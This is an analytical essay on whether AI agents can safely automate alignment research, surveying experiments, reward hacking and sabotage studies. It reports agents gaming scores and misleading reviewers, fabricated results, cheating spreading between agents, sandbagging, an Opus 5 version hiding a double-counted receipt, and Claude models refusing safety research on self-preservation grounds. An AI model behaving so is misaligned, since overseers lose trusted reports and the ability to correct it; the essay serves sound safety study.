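| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents had never seen. These tests varied in difficulty. The one for prompt injection put the model in a new setting where it used software tools, while the one for power seeking only used new games from a benchmark the agents already had. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

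Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, provided a harder test. Its agent invents new scenarios for conversations of up to five turns, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The methods improved on the untrained model for almost every failure, though by very different amounts. Chen and colleagues give detailed figures for two of the failures. The best prompt injection method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to 1. The best deception method lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A company that looked only at the benchmarks would think it had nearly eliminated deception in a model that still lies quite a lot when audited.

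Agents that worked on only one benchmark made little progress on others. One team, given a single prompt injection benchmark, closed 71% of the gap on it but only 2% on a second benchmark it had not seen, and performance on a third benchmark got worse. Three more teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, produced almost no average improvement on the others. The agents' success therefore depends on people having already found several different ways to measure the same failure.

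As a side effect, scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. The check on general ability did not catch these drops because its samples were too small to tell them apart from chance. The first version of the paper claimed to preserve general ability, and the current version qualifies this with "largely". In separate week-long runs, twelve agents at a time worked on ten safety problems at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and they improved both models on all ten. One submission for the smaller model scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests.

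The new title reflects the same caution. It omits "reliably" and describes the failures as "well-characterized", meaning that people have already described them and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues also removed a line from the introduction about using "an objective benchmark" to decide whether a fix works. The current version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because an AI judge does some of the grading.

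### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from people. They recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, which the experimenters implemented and scored the same way as the agents' methods.

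The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. On sycophancy, they closed 26% and 12%. The margin was smaller on deception, where Anthropic notes that the agents were about 20% ahead of the best human idea. Anthropic also reports figures of 85% and 20% for deception, but these compare the average of the agents' winning methods with the average of all the human ideas.

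Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct contest between people and agents. The people submitted a written idea and never saw its results, so they couldn't revise it. An idea scored zero unless it improved every benchmark without damaging the model's general abilities, and every human idea on reward hacking and social bias scored zero. The agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best.

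Picking the highest score from so many methods also inflates the result somewhat through luck. Suppose 150 methods were all equally good, and measurement noise typically moved a score by three points (another invented figure). The top one would still score about eight points above the average. Luck of that size could explain a good part of the agents' lead on sycophancy but not their lead on jailbreaks.

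Other results from the experiment suggest that the agents won because they could keep trying, not because their ideas were especially good. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both center on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on a single published technique. Thirty new runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs without one. That could mean that agents no longer need human direction, as Chen and colleagues suggest. It could also mean that the starting idea hardly matters for well-studied failures, because humans and agents draw on the same papers.

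Even so, the agents' persistence is useful because each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, excluding GPUs, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues imagine people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find.

### One Claude model training another

Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of the plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not invent new training methods, and it had to reduce all ten failures together without making any significantly worse.

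The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, which had gone through full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is the most impressive result in either experiment, and also the easiest to overrate. Sonnet spent those 60 hours working directly on the audit that produced the 65%, so the figure is not a held-out result. Anthropic calculates that Sonnet's solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal training procedure, but that procedure had to deal with many problems besides these ten. The early version of Opus had already had some training on alignment-related data, so Sonnet didn't start from nothing. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would last through the long reinforcement learning (training by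 trial and error) that companies use to make models better at other tasks.

The trial does show that a model can find a cheap and fairly effective fix for known failures in a slightly stronger model. It would have been much more worrying for the proposal if Sonnet had failed.

### Research with a higher or vaguer bar

Both of Anthropic's experiments gave the agents a score to improve and plenty of room to improve it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that also used a score but set a much harder goal. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the researchers' paper and had no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours.

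Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of its gain, but also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 didn't improve performance. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

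Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, so they no longer had to discover the technique themselves. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the published technique, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement the technique and gave up after some bad results. So an agent can fail to carry out an idea even when it doesn't have to come up with it.

This suggests that agents need more than a measurable goal to succeed. Epoch AI's agents had one, and each had about 40 times the computing power that a team in the August experiment used to train 150 methods, which was roughly 75 GPU-hours. The more likely explanation is that Epoch AI's agents had a harder task, because they had to beat a strong existing method with something new. Chen and colleagues measured progress from an untrained model, and their agents could reuse published techniques. The April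 experiment is a partial counterexample, since its agents far outdid existing methods that people had tuned, but the one method that Anthropic then tried in production did not help.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, additional credit for GPUs, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's version as they would any conference submission.

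Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with overall marks of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They also proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken, and one of the papers got 3 out of 4 for originality. But they judged evidence poorly. They dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the work wasn't good enough, they added caveats instead of changing the research.

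Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same problems. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) instead had agents choose their own questions. AI reviewers gave the five resulting papers favourable or borderline marks for a workshop, but rated them below the standard of a main conference and low on novelty. Nobody compared those marks with human ones.

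Newer models have already overtaken the ones in these tests, and Owen and Bye stress how fast the scores are rising. Agents may no longer fail at this kind of research in a year.

### Where agents are useful so far

The second premise holds best for reducing failures that people have already identified and can measure in several ways, when each attempt is quick and cheap. A fair amount of safety work fits this description. Companies must deal with jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy in every model they release, and a method that closes even half of the gap is worth having if it still works on a held-out test. Much of the engineering in other projects also fits, provided people decide what to investigate and what the results mean.

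The evidence is much weaker for tasks where it is unclear whether the metric measures the right thing. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of three case studies from Arcadia Impact, found that agents often misunderstood the purpose of an alignment task and pursued a metric that didn't capture it. Better benchmarks might fix some of this, but some failures have no benchmark because they are new or very rare. Others may only appear after a model has been working for days, which makes each attempt slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could fall behind capabilities for this reason, even with agents working on it.

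Hard-to-supervise tasks, such as putting together a safety assessment, have no clear test of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that later work exposes earlier mistakes in most fields, but may come too late to correct an overly optimistic safety assessment. None of these experiments shows that agents can do such tasks well, and the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues saw is a reason to doubt that they can.

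Supervising a superhuman AI is among the hardest problems in the field to measure, but Wen and colleagues built a version of it that can be scored, using two small models and questions with known answers. Other hard problems may allow similar substitutes. Someone has to design them and check that success on the substitute carries over to the real problem, which it did not in the production trial. Wen and colleagues expect designing and checking these substitutes to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, ahead of proposing and running experiments.

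## Wrong results that no one intended

The third premise holds only if people catch agents' errors, and any sabotage, often enough. Errors are the better place to start because an agent with no hidden goal can still report that a deceptive model is honest, just by making a mistake, overstating its results or chasing a score.

### Mistakes, overstatements and reward hacking

Suppose an agent is testing whether a new model lies to users. It could make an honest mistake if a bug in its code throws away the longest conversations, where most of the lies are, and it concludes that the model is honest. It could also overstate its result, for example by running 100 conversations correctly, finding no lies and writing that the model never deceives anyone. If its task is instead to make the model more honest, it could engage in reward hacking. It might notice that the grader gives full marks to any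 reply that sounds unsure and train the model to hedge everything, which would raise the score but leave the model misleading people as much as before.

The risk of overstatement is easy to underestimate in safety research because good news usually means finding no problem. A test too small to catch a model's lies leads to the same report as a test of an honest model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model lies in 1% of conversations. If the agent tests 100 conversations, the chance that none contains a lie is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The agent would need to test about 300 to bring that chance below 5%.

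The agents that tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers had this weakness. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to make a conclusion more compelling. If anything, the agents started with marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went the other way. But one agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The researcher who reviewed its paper called this "a huge leap". Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers and cited its approval in their final reports.

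Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a broader pattern. In its author's own use, current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks that are hard to check. This is one person's experience, but AI companies report similar behavior.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes a case from the company's own research in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged this, the model found that the script had set the result to the known answer, and that the integral that was supposed to produce that answer had never done so. According to the AI monitor that reviews such work, the model knew the claim was untrue when it made the edit. A person who did this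 would be accused of fabrication.

Even this case shows little sign of a hidden goal. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to eagerness to finish the task and a loose reading of instructions. It suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves more seriously than its predecessor partly because it is more persistent, especially when it reasons at length. OpenAI has seen the model fabricate other research results, though it describes the overall rates as low. It has not seen the model take a harmful action as part of a wider plan. Presumably the model was trying to make the draft look finished, regardless of what anyone believed about the equation.

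### Rerunning a method until the score improves

The three categories are harder to apply when an agent repeats the same experiment. Training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so the same method gives a slightly different score each time. Suppose an agent trains a model ten times with one method and reports only the best score. If we again assume three points of noise, the invented figure from the earlier example of 150 methods, that score would be about 4.6 points too high on average.

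An agent that runs a method ten times and reports only the best score could be making an honest mistake. It may have changed a minor setting each time and believed that the last change had helped, as human researchers often do. The agent could also be overstating its result, if it repeated the run for good reasons but left the nine worse scores out of its report. Reporting the average or the number of runs would have avoided this problem. It is reward hacking if the agent reruns the method because it expects a lucky score to move it up the leaderboard. In Anthropic's August experiment, one agent openly reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and that rerunning was therefore rational.

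The reported score is the same in all three cases. Chen and colleagues, who ran the August experiment, could tell that some agents were playing the lottery because they had the agents' written reasoning as well as their results. The results alone would have shown only that the scores did not repeat.

Researchers can test whether the method works without knowing the agent's motive. They can run it a few more times and average the new scores, which mostly removes the effect of luck. Motive matters when deciding how far to trust the agent's other work. An agent that deliberately exploited the leaderboard may well exploit the next weakness it finds, whereas one that misread noise needs better statistics.

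### How often Anthropic's agents cheated

In Anthropic's April experiment on training a strong model with a weak teacher, the agents found several ways to score well without solving the problem. Some noticed patterns in the data that gave away answers, such as that the most common answer to a math problem was often the right one. Some picked the luckiest of many training runs, used that model to train the next one, and repeated the process. Others used the scoring server to work out a few of the correct labels. On the coding task, where the student model was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, some agents ran the programs instead.

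Running the programs defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was a stand-in for people supervising an AI whose work they cannot check so easily. In most jobs, running them would be good practice. Whether something counts as reward hacking depends on the purpose of the task, and an agent can miss that purpose even when it understands every written rule.

Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, although they had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to game. When they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Restricting how often agents could ask for a score helped only when they were limited to around ten requests over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their requests and still cheated.

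Some of the tricks also passed a test meant to expose them. Wen and colleagues had set aside mathematics and coding problems that differed from the ones the agents trained on, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too, probably because the new problems had the same patterns. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of three machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, uses the drop from the public score to the held-out score to show whether a gain is real. This works when the shortcut is missing from the held-out data, which designers can ensure only for shortcuts they know about, such as ones they planted.

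After each run in the August experiment, an AI monitor read everything the agents had done, including their reasoning, and a second AI reviewed the suspicious cases in full. They confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Of these, 26 were lucky reruns, ten involved training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed proposals. Some methods fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard. None was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

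The eight attempts to mislead a reviewer are the most worrying because the reviewer is a safeguard. They are still not scheming if the agent was only trying to get a better score on its current task.

It is hard to say whether 2.4% is too high or too low. The monitor counted attempts that failed or that the agent later abandoned, so the figure overstates the damage. But the monitor could also miss cheating that it did not recognise or that never appeared in the agent's reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The rate was also measured in a carefully built setting, where agents never saw the test examples and could not train a model until a monitor had approved the code. The April experiment suggests that agents would cheat more in a looser setting, although Wen and colleagues give no comparable count.

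### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in both experiments could read one another's findings. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in one run on sycophancy, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%. This is weak evidence that sharing helps, since there was only one run of each kind. Sharing also lets bad ideas spread from one agent to another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how this happens in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it and an agent could pass all the visible tests only by cheating. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

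Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions that many companies would consider harmless. It said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

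When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

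Two explanations fit these results. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. But the cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that no program can pass without cheating, which would explain why many copied it even after a rejection. If the second explanation is right, marking a cheat as rejected is not enough, because other agents can still see the method. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops agents from copying them.

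Warnings worked well if they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet accepted or rejected the cheat, but 82% cheated if the system had already accepted it. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, a single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Cheating occurred among 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour, compared with 2% of the rest.

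Cheating carried over to new work only in some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, and in the large networks none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger for alignment research. In Vaid's tasks, cheating was the only way to pass, whereas Anthropic's agents could raise their scores honestly, and few of them cheated despite sharing a forum and a leaderboard. Results also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than the competing OpenAI model. The closest parallel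 in alignment research would be a benchmark whose answer key contains errors, so that honest work cannot score above a certain level and other agents imitate one that does.

### Errors that survive review

The errors described so far all left evidence that someone could find, such as a score that did not replicate or a script that never did the calculation. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about errors that competent reviewers approve. They set sabotage aside and argue that even agents with no hidden goal could lead developers to deploy a dangerously misaligned AI.

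They begin with Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success, and experts agree on whether an answer passes. Fuzzy tasks have no such test, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though few could define exactly what makes it one. The problem is hard-to-supervise tasks, where people's judgement is itself flawed. Physicists in the 19th century, for example, widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905.

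Alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks, even in work that looks well defined. For example, an agent that tests a model for deception must decide which kinds of lies to look for, how to build a situation that could elicit them, how to interpret ambiguous replies, and what to include in the summary. Each choice may look minor, but together they determine whether the test results are meaningful.

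Alignment researchers cannot give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does, so they have to rely on proxies, such as test scenarios, signals inside the model, or weaker models that can do less harm. Someone then has to judge how much the proxy reveals about what the powerful AI would do. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues on AISI's alignment team, compares this with drug development. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may mislead, while testing it on a patient gives a direct answer but could kill the patient. Capabilities researchers can move towards more direct tests, even checking whether a model makes money, and the risks are mostly financial and legal. The note expresses doubt that alignment has tests that are both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

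So far this applies to human researchers as much as to agents, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' errors may be harder to spot.

Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose that of every 100 papers an agent writes, ten contain an error that reviewers would catch and ten contain an error they would miss. Suppose also that training on the reviewers' verdicts cuts the first group to one and leaves the second unchanged. The reviewers now find errors in 1% of papers instead of 10%, and may reasonably feel that they can relax. But the true rate has only fallen from 20% to 11%, and as many flawed papers get past them as before. The problem could get worse if some of the hidden errors make results look more impressive, because training would then encourage them.

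Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, so the model under test can recognize what it is being tested for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not check for it. This mistake is trivial to fix once someone has pointed it out, but a model may also pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a test, which no reviewer would see.

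Agents can also produce far more research than people can, so even at the same error rate there are more errors to find, and reviewers have less time for each. Eventually the arguments may become too difficult for people to follow. A method for aligning superhuman AI could depend on concepts that no person understands, in which case more time and more reviewers would not help. This last concern is about future research; in April, Wen and colleagues found their agents' methods much quicker to check than to invent.

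The reasons differ in strength. The point about volume follows from arithmetic, and training on approval is an established practice that is well known to encourage flattery. But Bowkis and colleagues do not compare how often reviewers miss errors in human and AI research, and people also write papers to please reviewers. They do cite developers' own figures on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. These figures support the claim that models behave worse on harder tasks, but they are weaker evidence that reviewers would miss the errors. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, and they propose testing agents on finished research that has known answers but is too recent for the agents to have seen.

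Individual scientists often judge badly, but physics has advanced anyway because later experiments exposed their mistakes. Psychology has done less well, since its hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, researchers may discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after a misaligned AI has been deployed, so agents would have to get the assessment right the first time.

This would be too strong as a claim about all alignment research. Anthropic safely tested an agent's method directly on Claude Sonnet 4 and found that it did not help there. Developers can correct many errors by trying an idea on a model that cannot do much harm. The argument applies to errors that show up only in models capable of serious harm, or only once a model has real power to act, which are also the errors that a safety assessment most needs to rule out.

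### The comparison with other sciences

Alignment may not be special in this respect, since biologists and physicists also depend on proxies and fallible reviewers. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes this comparison for empirical alignment work. If he is right, whatever companies learn about checking AI-generated biology should also help them check AI-generated alignment research.

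Carlsmith acknowledges three limits to this reply. Mistakes in other sciences may do less harm, so review methods that are good enough for them may not be good enough for alignment research. Companies may also automate AI research well before the rest of science, in which case the lessons from biology would come too late to help alignment researchers. And some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than anything in those fields.

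The drug comparison shows how much the first of these matters. Testing a drug directly on people is dangerous, but regulators can limit a trial to a few dozen people and stop it at the first bad sign. Developers can run a similar trial of an AI that is too weak to resist being switched off, but this doesn't work if the AI behaves well because it recognises the trial. So the reply works for research on failures that a limited release would reveal, which include most known failures.

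### What a benchmark can settle

Another reply is to avoid human judgement where possible. Chen and colleagues argue that their kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. This argument has some force, since a method for reducing jailbreaks will score badly if the model complies with harmful requests, however persuasively an agent writes about the method.

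A benchmark is a proxy, and someone has to judge whether it measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are only proxies for how a model would misbehave in real use. When they required agents to look for more novel ways to reduce sycophancy, the winning method did at least as well on the benchmarks as the one found without that requirement, but worse in an open-ended audit.

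Agents could perhaps build the benchmarks too. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this at Meta by having an agent create tests for other research agents and revise them over ten rounds. A good test has to be difficult, since one that every model passes reveals little. But an agent can make any test difficult by making it impossible, so AI judges checked each version for validity.

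Without human help, the agent built a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. When people gave the agent detailed instructions and a set of sources for a test about peer review, the score fell to 66. A one-sentence instruction helped much less, leaving the score at 83. The tests the agent built without help also failed the validity checks more often. The judges caught several faults during the project, including files that leaked the answers, bugs so well known that the models had probably memorised them, and a book chapter that the agent cited but had never retrieved.

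This evidence is weak because the unaided result comes from one run, and the judges were the same model as the agent that built the tests. Li and colleagues expect agents to improve. But a valid test of research skill is easier to recognise than a valid test of honesty in a model that may know more than its examiners, so their result probably overstates how well agents would design alignment benchmarks.

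Mistakes also do more damage when agents design the measure. Misjudging one experiment makes one result wrong, but a flawed test of honesty passes its flaw on to every method that other agents then optimise against it, and the scores will keep rising.

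## Sandbagging and sabotage by research agents

An agent could also do bad research on purpose. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can while appearing to try. Research sabotage means deliberately making research wrong or misleading while appearing to help. Suppose a company asks an agent for a way to detect lies in a new model. If the agent thinks of a good method and hands in a mediocre one, it is sandbagging. If it recommends a method that it knows will miss most of the lies, it is sabotaging the research.

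Sandbagging may be harder for reviewers to spot than sabotage. Sabotage leaves something false or misleading in the work, which a good enough reviewer could find. But everything a sandbagging agent hands in may be correct, so to notice the problem, a reviewer would have to know what else the agent could have done.

An agent that sandbags or sabotages research intends to fall short and hides it. An agent that makes an honest mistake or lacks the ability has no such intention. An agent that openly refuses does intend to leave the work undone, but the company knows this and can give the job to someone else. Reward hacking is deliberate and often hidden, but the agent is trying to get a high score, and any damage to the research is a side effect.

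### A missing experiment

Suppose an agent tests whether a new model deceives its users. It runs 40 experiments well and accurately reports that it found no lies. But in none of them does it let the model fail at a long task and then ask how the task went, which is where a specialist would expect lies to be most likely.

Perhaps the agent didn't think of this experiment, decided it would cost too much, or couldn't construct a convincing long task. It may have disliked the idea of setting a trap for another model and quietly put its effort elsewhere, which would be sandbagging. If it had told the company about its objection, the same decision would have been a refusal. Or it may have wanted the new model to pass, which would make the omission sabotage.

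The company can test whether the agent was able to run the missing experiment by telling it to run it. If the agent does so competently, it had the ability. The company learns less if the agent runs it badly, because a sandbagging agent could do that on purpose.

The agent's written reasoning might give an ordinary explanation, such as the budget running out, but written reasoning can be incomplete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short phrases. While auditing expenses, an early version of Opus 5 noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice, and wrote in its reasoning that it would mention the overlap. The tool's translation at that point included the thought that a grader probably wouldn't care, although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the inflated total without mentioning the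 overlap.

The best evidence would probably come from repeating the assignment with different stakes. The company could give the same job to many copies of the agent, telling some that a bad result will delay the new model's release and others that it will not. An agent that overlooks the experiment by mistake should do so about as often in both groups. If the copies omit the experiment mainly when a release is at stake, the agent more likely has a motive for omitting it. This test works only if the agent believes what the company tells it.

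A single omission is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent is a saboteur. Suppose also that a saboteur would leave out the experiment 90% of the time and an honest agent 20% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) After one omission, the chance that the agent is a saboteur is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.043

or about 4%. If the agent leaves out the most revealing experiment in five separate projects, the same calculation gives 95%. However, the calculation assumes that an honest agent's omissions are independent of one another, and they probably aren't. An agent that doesn't know that models tend to lie about failed tasks will leave out that experiment every time, in which case five omissions are hardly better evidence than one.

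People who look for sabotage in practice face the same problem. In a LessWrong discussion of *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, a study in which people and AI models searched research code for planted flaws, one of the researchers recalled that it was often easy to find suspicious things but harder to tell whether they were intentional.

### Why an agent might do either

Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* gives three examples of how a misaligned AI might sabotage safety research: it could do sloppy work that slows the research down, produce results that make AI systems look safer than they are, or train a successor to be misaligned. A scheming agent would have reason to do any of these, because each would leave people less able to stop an AI that shared its goal.

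An agent could also have a much more modest motive, such as disagreeing with the project. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that two Claude models often objected to research intended to make models less inclined to preserve themselves or to report wrongdoing. These models refused openly, but a model that had the same objection and didn't want to refuse could do the work badly instead. An even narrower motive for sandbagging could be to avoid restrictions that would follow from a high score on a test of dangerous abilities.

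Carlsmith accepts that reviewers must meet a higher standard if an agent might be scheming. He compares this to reviewing the work of an employee who might be trying to make the company fail, which would require much stricter checks than if the worry were only that the employee makes mistakes or tries to look good in performance reviews. Unlike an agent that only wants approval, a saboteur has a reason to care whether someone finds a flaw in its work after the project ends.

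This weakens his comparison between alignment and other sciences because, as he notes, reviewers in physics and biology have generally not faced much active sabotage.

### Whether an AI that can do serious science would scheme

Some people think that any AI able to do science at the level of top human researchers would scheme by default. Carlsmith calls this view "if science then scheming" and discusses two arguments for it. The first is that such science requires an AI that understands its own situation, makes plans and pursues long-term goals, and that any such AI will scheme. The second is that an AI that thinks this well would at some point reflect on what it really wants, find that this differs from what people want, and decide to take power from them.

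Carlsmith does not try to refute these arguments in depth, but he doubts that alignment research requires such a dangerous combination of traits. The field has a long-term aim, but a single agent may only need to aim at finishing its current experiment. An agent that studies how models work internally may not need to know much about its own circumstances. Developers might also be able to divide the dangerous traits among several systems instead of building one with all of them.

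He also thought in 2025 that the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. If AI reaches the level of top researchers soon, the first models to do so may resemble those models and be trained in similar ways, so they may not scheme either. This argument is a little weaker now that agents work for days towards a single goal, but an agent can pursue a week-long task without having any goals that extend beyond it.

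Carlsmith points out that the claim leads to strong predictions about how much science an AI can do without scheming. So far, agents have invented training methods that beat human ones in Anthropic's experiments, and the cheating that Anthropic found there looked like attempts to get a better score. This is evidence against the idea that scheming appears as soon as an AI can do any original research, but it is weak evidence about top-level science, because the agents have not reached that level. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 was still well below its human researchers and engineers. Someone who believes the claim could also reply that a competent schemer would not appear to be scheming.

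The argument from reflection seems weaker to begin with. An AI that asks itself what it really wants might find that it wants roughly what its developers trained it to want. Reflection would lead to a bid for power only if alignment training had already failed to some extent. Reflection could make that failure more dangerous, but the argument gives no independent reason to expect it.

### Using agents that might be scheming

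The simplest of Carlsmith's three responses to the danger of scheming is to use systems that do not scheme. This would avoid much of the extra review, but a company would need good grounds for believing that its agents aren't scheming.

Developers could instead try to detect and prevent scheming. Carlsmith expects AI to help with this research well before it matches the best human experts. But a scheming agent would have more reason to sabotage research on detecting schemers than almost any other project, so the help would have to come from systems that people have better reason to trust, or take a form that people can check.

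His last response is to accept that an agent may be scheming and use it only for work that people can check robustly. If a schemer could fool every test of its motives, people would have to rely on checking the work itself.

Even perfect checks on finished work would not force an agent to hand in its best ideas. Carlsmith's "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis is, roughly, that if people can recognise good work on a task, they can train or otherwise push a capable AI to produce it. If he is right, good checks would deal with sandbagging as well as sabotage. The missing experiment suggests that good work can be hard to recognise, though. A reviewer may be able to confirm that each of the 40 experiments was sound without being able to tell that the most important one is absent.

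A company can combine the responses, for example by using simple systems with no long-term goals for some research and closely reviewed agents for the rest. How much it can rely on the first response depends on whether current models sabotage research when they get the chance.

### Tests in a simulated AI company

In the UK AI Security Institute's first study of sandbagging and sabotage by research agents, Souly and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant at a leading AI company, while another AI model played the user and made up the results of any commands. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the work involved, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the research would change the assistant itself or a different model. In some, the assistant had to write training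 data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself.

An AI grader flagged a small number of runs as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of these and found no sabotage. In most of the reviewed runs, the model had made a poor choice but given a reasonable justification for it.

Refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do safety research. Their reasons included that some self-preservation is legitimate, that models should not help train themselves, and that people should approve such sweeping changes. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests, declining to help format text for the study on the grounds that the research involved deception.

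Overall, the models refused equally often whether the research would change them or another model. The purpose of the research affected refusals much more. This fits better with objections to particular projects than with a general drive for survival, which would be expected to cause more refusals when the research was about the models themselves. However, a model protecting itself might also have refused research on another model if it expected that model to replace it.

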